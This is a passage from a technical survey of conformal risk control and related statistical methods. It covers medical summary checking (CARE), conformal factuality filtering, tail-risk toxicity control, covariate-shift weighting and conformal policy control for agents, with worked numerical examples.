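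To bring the average back within 10%, the developer can subtract the excess from the tolerance before applying the rule. The last setting must then have a true risk below this lower tolerance. Aldirawi and colleagues tested this on object detection in COCO photographs, with a loss that penalized both missing objects and reporting too many. They used 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a tolerance of 33%. The detector reported an average of 8.7 objects per image with the corrected rule, compared with 5.1 with the ordinary rule and 12.6 when they replaced each loss by its worst value.

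The corrected rule exceeded the tolerance in about 1% of splits and the ordinary rule in 48%. But the ordinary rule's average risk was already close to 33%, and a guarantee in expectation bounds only the average. The correction also lowered the tolerance to about 29%, below the measured risk of about 32% at the last setting, so the theorem's condition for the corrected rule apparently did not hold.

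### Slack or tests

Learn-then-Test can search the same settings without assuming the loss is monotone, and it also gives a confidence level. With simple Hoeffding p-values and the Bonferroni correction, its margin is close to the slack of Aldirawi and colleagues, plus an extra term for the failure probability. The table compares how many errors the developer can allow in the running example.

| Method | Guarantee at 10% | 100 settings | 1,000 settings |
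|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered tolerance, Hoeffding | On average | 42 | 33 |
| Lowered tolerance, exact binomial tail | On average | about 75 | about 69 |
| Bonferroni, Hoeffding | With 95% confidence | 38 | 29 |
| Bonferroni, exact binomial tail | With 95% confidence | 69 | 64 |
| Fixed order, stopping at the first failure | With 95% confidence | 84 | 84 |
| Fixed order, stopping at the first failure | On average | 99 | 99 |

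For 0-or-1 losses, the choice of bound matters more than the choice of guarantee. The exact Bonferroni test allows far more errors than the Hoeffding correction for the average, yet it still keeps the average loss within 10% if the developer has a safe setting to use when nothing passes. Giving up the confidence level would allow only about five or six more errors, so testing is usually better when the developer has no good order for the settings. Only testing can be used without knowing a safe setting in advance, although it may then approve nothing.

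If the risk falls fairly steadily as caution increases, searching in a fixed order is better still, because the number of settings no longer matters. The search does badly when the risk rises above the tolerance and then falls again, but Bonferroni or a lowered tolerance can still find safe settings after the rise.

The stability correction is most useful for smooth graded losses and for selective prediction, when the developer cares about the average over many deployments. On ImageNet the correction was 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the general bound at the same sample size. A developer who needs a proven guarantee for a single deployment should use the tests instead, because the stability correction relies on an estimated β and gives no confidence level.

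## Medical summaries checked by both procedures

Conformal risk control suits a single setting with a monotone loss, while Learn-then-Test can search a grid of settings. A language model that summarises medical records may need both, because its summaries can include statements that the source doesn't support (hallucinations) or leave out something important. In *CARE* (June 2026), Bedi, Lin and colleagues describe a safety layer called Conformal Assessment for Risk Evaluation, which limits hallucinations with conformal risk control and omissions with Learn-then-Test. The system leaves the summary unchanged and marks sentences for a clinician to check.

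### The pipeline and its two losses

CARE works in five steps:

1. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B in the main tests, summarises each source document.
2. On the calibration documents, GPT-5 labels every sentence. It decides whether the source supports each summary sentence, whether each source sentence is important enough to belong in the summary, and whether the summary covers it.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, answers the same questions five times per sentence, and CARE averages the answers into scores between 0 and 1.
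4. The developer uses the labels and scores to choose thresholds.
5. For a new document, CARE needs only the scores. It flags summary sentences with weak support and source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary.

For hallucinations, the loss is 1 if a summary contains any unsupported sentence without a flag, and 0 otherwise. CARE flags every summary sentence with a support score of at most λ. Raising λ can only add flags, so the loss is monotone and the ordinary rule of conformal risk control applies. The main tests use a tolerance of 15%, which Bedi and colleagues call a moderate target, not a clinical recommendation. With 350 calibration documents, the rule allows unflagged hallucinations in up to 51 of them.

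For omissions, the loss is the share of a document's true omissions that CARE fails to flag. A true omission is a source sentence that GPT-5 labels as important and not covered. If a document has none, the loss is zero. CARE flags a source sentence only if its importance score is at least τ and its score for being missing is at least γ. Lowering either threshold can only add flags, but threshold pairs can't all be ranked from least to most cautious. For example, moving from τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 to τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3 can add some flags and remove others.

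Bedi and colleagues therefore test 441 pairs with Learn-then-Test, again with a tolerance of 15%, and a failure probability of 5%. They test in a fixed order, starting with the pair that flags the whole source and moving to pairs with a larger sum τ + γ. CARE uses the passing pair with the fewest flags. A pair passes the Hoeffding–Bentkus test if its average loss is at most about 10.9% on 350 documents, or 6.5% on 86. With fewer than 19 documents, no pair can pass, and CARE flags the whole source.

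Calibrating the importance threshold alone and then adding a fixed threshold for coverage fails because the extra condition removes flags after the calibration. In the tests, this raised the omission risk to between 19% and 50%.

Another valid simplification is to multiply the two scores into a single score with one threshold, which gives the settings a natural order again. With the same guarantee, this approach needed fewer flags than the grid on two of the five datasets and more on the other three.

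### Realised risks and the amount left to read

Bedi and colleagues used five collections of documents and averaged the results over 100 random splits, with 70% of the documents for calibration.

| Source documents | Calibration documents | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
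| Doctor–patient dialogues (ACI-Bench) | 86 | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC-BHC) | 350 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Radiology findings (MIMIC-CXR) | 350 | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Private hospital records | 350 | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Research articles (SumPubMed) | 350 | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Every average risk is within the 15% tolerance. The omission risks are lower partly because a pair has to pass with a margin, and partly because testing in a fixed order can stop too early. On the radiology findings, an unrestricted search over all 441 pairs found one with 60% fewer flags and a risk of 11.6%, but such a search has no guarantee.

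The main drawback is reading time. On the three collections with long documents, CARE flags 62–72% of the source. For the private hospital records, it flags 236 of 359 sentences per admission, so a clinician saves only about a third of the reading. Hallucination flags take much less time to review, at one to eight sentences per summary. Withholding whole summaries with the same kind of guarantee would have rejected 28–84% of them.

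The workload also depends on the scoring model. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the calibrated system still met the hallucination target, but only by flagging every summary sentence.

In a small trial of an earlier version, three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, did 75 reviews. They found 50% of the omissions without CARE and 60% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Including the omissions that CARE flagged but the clinicians missed raises the second figure to 79%. Reviews took 11 minutes with or without CARE. The clinicians corrected 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones, so there is no sign that the flags led to more corrections. The guarantee limits how many errors go unflagged, but a reader may still ignore a flag.

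### What the 15% refers to

Each example here is a whole document rather than a sentence. In the summaries of doctor–patient dialogues, 4.4% of sentences are hallucinations and CARE flags 87.5% of them, so about one sentence in 180 is an unflagged hallucination. But a summary has about 27 sentences, and one summary in eight contains at least one unflagged hallucination.

The guarantee limits the average share of omissions that go unflagged per document, so most documents can still have an unflagged omission. In the three collections of long documents, CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56–94% of documents. Documents without omissions also lower the average. If half the summaries omit nothing, a 15% tolerance allows CARE to miss, on average, 30% of the omissions in the other half.

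Bedi and colleagues state the two guarantees separately. The hallucination guarantee is an average over calibration sets, while the omission guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Together they limit the average sum of the two losses to 34.25%. Even if the omission risk is 100% on the 5% of calibration sets where its guarantee can fail, it averages at most 19.25%, and hallucinations add at most 15%. The guarantees don't give the probability that one hospital's thresholds meet both tolerances.

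A hospital that wants both risks within tolerance could also choose the hallucination threshold by testing, with a failure probability of 2.5% for each risk. By the union bound, both risks would then be at most 15% with 95% confidence. With 350 calibration documents, the hospital could allow unflagged hallucinations in at most 39 of them, instead of 51.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Both guarantees are relative to GPT-5's labels. If GPT-5 accepts a false statement, the calibration step counts it as correct. Let η be the share of documents in which a clinician would find an unflagged hallucination but GPT-5's labels show none. Then

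average risk by the clinician's labels ≤ α + η

More calibration documents don't make η smaller. Only better labels do.

To check the labels, two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents. In the summaries of doctor–patient dialogues, GPT-5 recognised on average only 48% of the sentences that a clinician had marked as hallucinated. For omissions, Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, where 1 means identical labels. On the dialogues, GPT-5 scored 0.66 against the clinicians, who scored 0.72 against each other. On the hospital notes, the scores were 0.80 and 0.85. Clinicians also differ on what a summary should include, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

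Bedi and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and measured the risks again with the clinicians' labels. Across all 46 documents, CARE flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians identified. The results were worse on the 15 dialogues. One summary had an unflagged hallucination by GPT-5's labels, but three or four did by the clinicians' labels (20% or 27%). The omission risk was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. These samples are too small to establish that the true risk exceeds 15%, but they show that the measured risk can depend heavily on who does the labelling.

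A further test simulated worse labels by randomly removing 20% of the hallucinations GPT-5 had labeled. After recalibration, the risk was at most 15.9% on every dataset. Random mistakes at this level do little harm, partly because many faulty summaries contain several hallucinations.

Mistakes that the labelling and scoring models share are more dangerous. When the missing labels were concentrated on sentences that GPT-5-mini also scored as supported, the risk on the private hospital records rose to 27.1%. Such overlap is plausible because the two models belong to the same family. Of 19 hallucinated sentences that GPT-5 missed in the dialogue summaries, GPT-5-mini gave seven the highest possible support score.

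A hospital can avoid this problem by calibrating on clinicians' labels, but these take a lot of work. The hospital notes and their summaries had about 127 sentences per document, so 50 documents would mean labeling over 6,000 sentences. A calibration set of 50 is large enough for the guarantee, but it leads to more flags. On the hospital notes, CARE flagged 84 source sentences per document with 50 calibration documents and 71 with 350.

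### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal factuality deletes doubtful statements instead of flagging them. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into separate claims, score each one and remove those below a threshold. The loss is 1 if any remaining claim is false. This is almost the same as CARE's hallucination loss, and the guarantee also holds on average, with a single parameter, α.

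Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. On short biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were entirely correct. Removing about half of the claims raised the share of entirely correct answers to around 80%. The share rose by about 15 percentage points on general questions when a quarter of the claims were removed, and by the same amount on mathematics problems when a tenth were removed. Because there were so few calibration examples, the results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits.

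*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the method treats an answer as factual if each claim is factual on its own. This is a problem for mathematical arguments, because a remaining step may make no sense without one that the filter removed.

An empty answer also counts as correct because it contains no false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict targets often led to empty or uninformative answers, even when the model had a reference text containing the answer. They propose reporting how many answers are non-empty and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

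They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, which pushed the share of correct answers below the target. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set could bring the share back to the target, but it left many more answers empty. Using a larger scoring model did not reliably help, since small models that check whether a text supports a claim did as well as language models that used over 100 times as much computation.

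In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), Rehman and Yeh measured how much text filtering removed from the answers of a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim left after filtering.

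| Target for fully supported answers | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.7% | 79.3% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 79.6% | 51.4% | 74.4% |
| 95% | 36.5% | 17.2% | 51.2% |

On Natural Questions, 65% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. At the 95% target, the filter removed 89% of the claims on average and left 83% of the answers empty. Among the non-empty answers, 89% were fully supported, which is below the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers all answers and counts the empty ones as successes. But a user who reads only the non-empty answers can't assume that 95% of them are fully supported.

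The small calibration set makes this worse. With 30 examples and a 95% target, the threshold equals the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set, so one false claim with a high score can leave most answers empty. With 1,000 examples, 49 answers could contain unsupported claims above the threshold. But more data would not help a scoring method that doesn't separate true claims from false ones. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, with 21% of answers non-empty on Natural Questions at the 95% target.

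### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

A system can also offer several answers instead of shortening one. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that draws answers from a model until the set probably contains an acceptable one. It uses three thresholds: one rejects answers that are too similar to earlier ones, another rejects answers of low estimated quality, and the third determines when to stop. Quach and colleagues choose all three with Learn-then-Test, so the guarantee has both a tolerance and a confidence level.

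The number of samples needed depends on how often the model succeeds. If each answer is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, then k answers all fail with probability (1−p)^k. If p is 30%, seven answers are enough for a tolerance of 10%. If p is 10%, all 20 answers in a set of 20 still fail 12% of the time. Quach and colleagues stop at 20 answers, so a poor model may have no setting that passes.

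They tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions with a failure probability of 5%. The average error rate over 100 trials never exceeded the tolerance. On the trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop drawing answers gave sets that averaged less than half the size of those from drawing a fixed number.

The guarantee doesn't identify which answer is acceptable, so the user still has to find it. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second procedure that picks out individual sentences, with its own limit on the chance that any of them is wrong. Both guarantees have a confidence level, so the union bound can combine them. If δ is 5% for each, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

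Here too, the way outputs were labeled limits what the guarantee means. An X-ray report counted as acceptable if a separate model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. A news summary needed only enough word overlap with a human-written one, so an acceptable summary could still be false.

### Limiting the worst outputs

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to limit the conditional value-at-risk of toxicity, such as the average toxicity over the worst 10% of prompts. The user chooses the size of this tail as well as α and δ.

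The system draws responses until an automatic toxicity score falls below a threshold. For calibration, people rate the responses, and the loss for each prompt is the highest human rating among the responses the threshold would let through. Relaxing the threshold never lowers this loss, so the reasoning behind risk-controlling prediction sets applies. The method remains valid even when the automatic score is wrong, but an inaccurate score makes the system draw more responses.

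The tests used 10,000 prompts, 60% of them for calibration, with 40 responses per prompt from LLaMA 2 7B. The confidence level was 95%, and the tolerances ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. The average toxicity in the tail stayed within the tolerance for tails of 50%, 25% and 10%. An existing toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and retrained, biased copies of it supplied the automatic scores.

The main version of the method also relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples. Two other versions have finite-sample guarantees but required more responses per prompt. The simpler one assumes the worst possible toxicity for a small share of prompts (1.8% with 6,000 calibration prompts). If toxicity can be as high as 1, that share alone adds about 0.18 to the average over the worst 10%, so this version can't certify a tolerance of 0.15 for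 that tail even if no calibration response is toxic. With 1,000 calibration prompts, it would add 0.43.

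## Agents and data that change after calibration

The users of a deployed system and the questions they ask change after calibration. Every procedure so far assumes that new examples resemble the calibration examples. When they don't, the guarantee can fail badly, and the developer can't detect the failure from the calibration data.

Suppose a hospital calibrates a classifier on 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are routine cases and 100 are emergencies. With a tolerance of 10%, conformal risk control allows 99 errors on these patients. At the chosen threshold, the classifier makes 54 errors on routine patients (6%) and 45 on emergencies (45%). Then a neighbouring emergency department closes, and emergencies become half of all new patients. If each group's error rate stays the same, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 45% = 25.5%. Requiring 95% confidence that the error rate is within tolerance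 would reduce the allowance to 84 errors, but with the same split between the groups, the new error rate would still be about 22%.

### Weighting by a known likelihood ratio

In this example, only the mix of patients has changed. A patient with given symptoms has the same chance of each diagnosis as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of answers for each input does not. The developer can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration example that have become more common. The weight is the likelihood ratio

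w(x) = (probability of x among new inputs) / (probability of x among calibration inputs)

For emergencies this is 50%/10% = 5, and for routine patients it is 50%/90% = 0.56. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced these weights for prediction sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended them to any monotone loss. For a new input x, the developer chooses the least cautious setting with

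(Σ w(Xᵢ) × Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) × B) / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α

where Xᵢ is the i-th calibration input, Lᵢ(λ) is its loss and B is the largest possible loss. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule.

The weights of the 1,000 calibration patients add up to 1,000. For a new emergency patient, the weighted errors can therefore total at most 0.1 × 1,005 − 5 = 95.5. They total 255 at the old threshold, so the developer has to lower the threshold. Suppose the new threshold gives the errors in the last row of the table.

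| | Routine | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration patients | 900 | 100 |
| Share of new patients | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 |
| Errors at the old threshold | 54 (6%) | 45 (45%) |
| Errors at the new threshold | 36 (4%) | 15 (15%) |

The weighted errors total 36 × 0.56 + 15 × 5, or about 95, so this threshold passes. If the observed rates are accurate, the error rate on new patients is 9.5%. The drawback is that the lists must be longer to reduce the number of errors on the calibration set from 99 to 51.

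The proof differs from the ordinary one in a single step. In the ordinary proof, each of the 1,001 patients is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, that probability is proportional to the patient's weight, so each emergency patient is nine times as likely to be the new one as each routine patient. The expected loss is then a weighted average, which the rule keeps within the tolerance.

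Weights can also make a system less cautious. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the prediction sets shrink when the shift makes easy inputs more common.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative because a few examples carry much of the weight. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a smaller effective sample size, which makes the error rate vary more from one calibration set to another. A common estimate of that size is (Σw)²/Σw². For the hospital, the 1,000 weighted patients are about as informative as 360 patients drawn from the new mix.

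Weighting cannot correct for inputs that never occur in the calibration distribution. If the hospital calibrated only on adults and then starts treating children, the likelihood ratio for children is infinite. The weights above also fail if a new disease changes what the same symptoms indicate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the developer can still apply the ordinary rule in that case, after multiplying each loss by a likelihood ratio for the input and answer together. But the developer must know that ratio and an upper limit on it, and this is rarely possible with a new disease.

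### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled data

A hospital that doesn't know how its patients have changed can estimate the change from the new patients' inputs, before their diagnoses are confirmed. It can train a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from the calibration inputs. If this classifier gives input x a probability p of being new, then p/(1−p) is proportional to the likelihood ratio, and the unknown constant cancels in the weighted rule. *KMM-CP* (2026) instead uses kernel mean matching, which weights the calibration inputs so that they resemble the new ones on average.

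Errors in estimated weights weaken the guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a result of Lei and Candès that the error rate of prediction sets can exceed the tolerance by at most half the average absolute error of the weights. Suppose the hospital estimates that 40% of new patients are emergencies when the true share is 50%. Its weights are then 4 and 0.67 instead of 5 and 0.56, and their average error over calibration patients is 0.2. Half of that is 10 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 10%, the bound allows an error rate of up to 20%.

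The actual increase in error is usually smaller. If the threshold gives error rates of 5% for routine patients and 17.5% for emergencies, the hospital expects an overall error rate of 10% and gets 11.25%. But a hospital that has no labels for its new patients cannot measure this difference.

### Adding a confidence level

The weighted rule bounds only the average error rate over calibration sets. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park et al., 2021) adds a confidence level by using rejection sampling to turn the calibration set into a smaller sample from the new distribution. If no weight exceeds b, the method keeps each calibration example of weight w with probability w/b. In the hospital example b is 5, so the developer keeps every emergency patient and about one in nine routine patients, or about 100 of each. The ordinary binomial test applies to these 200 patients because they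 have the new mix. With a tolerance of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the test allows 12 errors, or 6%. Without a shift, the developer could use all 1,000 patients, and the test would allow 8.4%.

The result depends on which examples the random step keeps, so two analysts with the same data can get different thresholds. A simpler method avoids this. The new error rate is at most b times the old one, so the developer tests all 1,000 patients against a tolerance of 10%/5 = 2%. That test allows only 12 errors, so the lists become much longer.

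When the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues use an interval for each weight and choose a threshold that is safe for every combination within those intervals. They can guarantee such intervals if the distributions are smooth enough. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts this approach to cases where the mix of answers changes, such as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) estimates the ratio on one part of the data, applies rejection sampling to the rest, and corrects for the estimation error. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

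Rejection sampling wastes data when few people have a large ratio. Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one, for a ratio of about 21. Rejection sampling then keeps only about 5% of the calibration examples, although 99% of new inputs are almost unaffected. Pournaderi proves a confidence guarantee for the weighted threshold, which uses every example. The guarantee's main term depends on the average ratio among the fraction α of new inputs with the largest ratios. With a tolerance of α = 5%, that average is 5.2, so the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 5 instead of 21.

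Large ratios still require many calibration examples. For a ratio of up to 4, with α and δ both at 5%, Pournaderi's simplest bound needs 9,600 examples before it can certify any set smaller than the full list of answers, while a sharper version needs 1,100.

Almeida and colleagues adapt Learn-then-Test by multiplying each loss by its weight and testing whether the average is below the tolerance. In the hospital example, the weighted losses range from 0 to 5, which would make the simple Hoeffding margin five times as large, or 19 percentage points. To avoid such a wide margin, they use the betting method, which adapts to how much the weighted losses actually vary.

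### A bound for any shift

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound that needs no weights and covers any kind of shift. It uses the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the developer applies the ordinary rule to independent examples from different distributions, then

average loss ≤ α + B × Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁)

where TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁) is the distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the new example. The sum runs over all n calibration examples, so the bound soon becomes useless. With 1,000 examples, a distance of 0.01% for each adds 10 percentage points and doubles the permitted error rate. At 0.09% the bound reaches 100%. In the hospital example the distance is 40%, because the probability of an emergency rises from 10% to 50%, and the bound is 40,010%. Collecting more calibration data makes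 it worse.

When all the calibration examples come from one distribution, a direct argument gives a much tighter bound. The chosen threshold does not depend on the new patient, so replacing one patient distribution with another at distance d changes the average loss by at most B × d. For the hospital this gives 10% + 40% = 50%, compared with an actual error rate of 25.5%. Barber and colleagues' bound for prediction sets uses a weighted average of the distances, so a developer can give older examples less weight. All these bounds require a limit on a distance that developers can seldom measure, particularly for complex inputs such as images or text.

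### Adjusting the tolerance as errors arrive

If the right answers become known soon after each prediction, the developer can react to errors without modelling the shift at all. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this approach in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. The system keeps a working tolerance a and updates it after every prediction:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if prediction t was an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α at 10% and γ at 1%, each error lowers the working tolerance by 0.9 percentage points and each correct prediction raises it by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten is an error.

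If the working tolerance falls below zero, the system returns every possible answer. It then can't make an error, so the tolerance rises again and never falls below −γ. Adding up the updates over T predictions therefore gives

share of errors ≤ α + (a₁ + γ) / (γT)

With a starting tolerance of 10%, the share of errors is at most 11.1% after 1,000 predictions and 10.1% after 10,000. These limits hold for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses. In the hospital example, the system would make most of the necessary correction within roughly 100 patients.

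This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones because it limits only the long-run share of errors. A system that returned every possible answer for nine patients and an empty list for the tenth would also satisfy it. The errors may cluster in the period after a shift, or among emergency patients. The method also needs the right answer for each prediction, which a hospital may learn months later or never. Prinster and colleagues list extensions to other losses and to an agent's decisions. These also bound the average risk over a long run, so an agent that must not cause harm in its first week of deployment needs a stronger guarantee.

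### When an agent changes its own data

An agent that learns a new way of acting also changes the data it will encounter. For example, a new version of a protein-design system might try bolder designs than the old one, while its developer has calibration data only from the old version. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, uses the fact that the agent itself causes this shift. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The agent can compute these probabilities under both the old and new policies, so it knows the likelihood ratio without estimating it.

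The ratio lets an agent estimate a new policy's risk from the old policy's data. But if the agent does this for many candidate policies and deploys the least conservative one whose estimated risk is acceptable, it will tend to choose a policy whose risk it has underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues instead calibrate how far the new policy may depart from the old one.

Call the safe policy π₀ and the new one π₁. For a limit β, the constrained policy gives action a in situation x a probability proportional to

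min(π₁(a|x), β × π₀(a|x))

A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the safe policy, record its actions and losses, and split the records into training and calibration data.
2. Train a new policy on the training data by any method.
3. Starting from the smallest β on a grid, weight each calibration record by the probability of its action under the constrained policy divided by its probability under the safe one. Add the largest possible loss, B, with the largest possible weight, and check that the weighted average is at most α.
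4. Increase β until a value fails, and keep the last one that passed.
5. Draw actions from the new policy and accept each with probability min(1, β × π₀/π₁), drawing again after a rejection. The accepted actions follow the constrained policy.

Suppose the protein designer chooses among three kinds of change. Kinds A and B always give a protein that a laboratory can make, while kind C fails half the time. The safe policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The developer has 1,000 calibration records from the safe policy, with 100 uses of C and 50 failures, and sets a tolerance of 10%.

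| Limit β | A | B | C | True failure rate | Weighted average in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (safe policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 59% | 20% | 9.8% | 9.96% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| 6 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30.0% | 30.4% |

On this grid the search stops at β = 1 and keeps 0.9. The agent can use C about twice as often as before, though far less often than the new policy would. A developer who wants a different tolerance can repeat the calibration without retraining either policy.

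### The guarantee and its conditions

The failure rate need not rise steadily with β, so the ordinary proof for monotone losses does not apply. Prinster and colleagues prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures instability: the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. If α is 10%, B is 1 and such a swap changes β by 1% on average, the bound is 10.9%. Their related bound for general non-monotone losses also needs a limit on how fast the loss can change with the setting, which depends on the outside world. Here the limit on the ratio takes over that role, because changing β by some factor changes the probability of any action by at most the same factor.

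The theorem requires the safe policy's true risk to be at most α and the losses to lie between 0 and B. The policies must all give positive probability to the same actions, which the developer can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one. The safe policy must also pass the check on the calibration data. The distribution of situations must stay the same, because the policy probabilities no longer describe the whole shift if users start asking different questions or the agent's actions change what they ask.

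The guarantee bounds the risk averaged over situations and calibration sets, with no confidence level. A developer also can't observe ε directly, so the theorem does not certify that a particular agent's risk is at most α.

Over several rounds, the calibration data come from a series of policies, each of which depends on earlier results. Computing the exact weights would require summing over every possible order of the data, which is impractical. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, and estimate the largest weight from a sample of actions. Their theorem covers the exact weights but not this approximation, which they test only in experiments.

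### Experiments with changing policies

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control on a model that selected its own training records, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. They used datasets on robot arm movements, aerofoil noise and medical spending. They marked unusual records as likely to violate an artificial constraint, so favouring uncertain records made violations more likely. The model started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and selected ten more, one at a time. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the 20% target while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the final predictions were better than those of the unconstrained model.

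A harder experiment used artificial test functions that imitate protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. The safe policy learned from about 100,000 sequences that a simpler search had produced. The model then trained for 20 rounds on its own better and worse proposals. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without control, but a developer using control could lower it by choosing a smaller α.

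Moderate control also gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials. But these gains came at tolerances above 60%. Such a high failure rate may be acceptable when a failure only wastes a test, but not for medical advice.

The last experiment compared the method with a standard optimiser that learns where a constraint holds. Three versions of the optimiser, which differed in how randomly they explored, all had violation rates above the 40% target. Adding conformal policy control kept the rate well below 40% in each case, with similar or better rewards. The task had only two dimensions, and the safe policy started mostly inside the permitted region, so the results are weak evidence about agents with more complicated choices.

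### Shifts that remain uncovered

All the weighting methods need a description of what has changed. If a hospital corrects for the age of its patients but a new scanner also alters the images, the age weights don't correct for the scanner. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts with conformal martingales, which resemble the betting game for risk bounds. The bettor's money grows when new data stop looking like the old. This growth can alert a developer to recalibrate, but only after enough altered data have arrived, and errors on those data may already have caused harm.

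An attacker can shift the data on purpose. The worst-case version of conformal risk control covers only a stated set of changes to the input. If that set contains only small changes to each pixel, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image. An attacker may also be able to find ordinary, unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong and send only those, which makes the error rate 100% even though the threshold was properly calibrated.

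Repeated recalibration on the same data can also break a guarantee, even if the data distribution doesn't change. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model and calibrates each on the same 1,000 examples with a failure probability of 5%. The chance that at least one version exceeds the tolerance may be as high as 50%. If the developer fixed all ten versions in advance, a Bonferroni correction, which calibrates each version with a failure probability of 0.5%, keeps that chance to at most 5%.

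That correction fails if the developer uses the calibration results to improve the next version. In the extreme case, a developer who trains on the calibration examples that the model got wrong could reach zero errors on the calibration set with little improvement on new examples. The developer can avoid this by testing each version on fresh data. The 1,000 examples could be split into ten sets of 100, one for each version, but each version would then be allowed at most four errors.

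## What each procedure lets a user specify, and how many examples it takes

The table compares the main procedures a developer could choose in the running example, with one finished model and 1,000 fresh examples. The tolerance is 10%, and the confidence level is 95% for procedures that have one. The last column assumes that each loss is 0 or 1.

| Procedure | What it certifies | What the user sets | Data | Must the loss be monotone? | Several risks at once? | Errors allowed in 1,000 |
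|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | The rule an algorithm picks, here from 59,049 candidates | ε, δ | Independent | No | No | 57 |
| PAC prediction sets | The share of missed answers at the chosen threshold | α, δ | Independent | Yes | No | 84 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | The average loss at the chosen setting | α, δ | Independent | Yes | Yes | 84 |
| Learn-then-Test, fixed order | The risk of every approved setting | α, δ, the order | Independent | No | Yes | 84 |
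| Learn-then-Test, 1,000 settings in any order | The risk of every approved setting | α, δ, the list | Independent | No | Yes | 64 |
| Conformal risk control | The loss on a new example, averaged over calibration sets | α | Exchangeable | Yes | Yes | 99 |
| Conformal risk control, lowered tolerance, 1,000 settings | The loss on a new example, averaged over calibration sets | α, the list, a safe fallback | Independent | No | Yes | About 69 |

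Specifying a confidence level reduces the number of errors allowed from 99 to 84. If the developer can't put 1,000 settings in a sensible order, the number falls by another 20, to 64.

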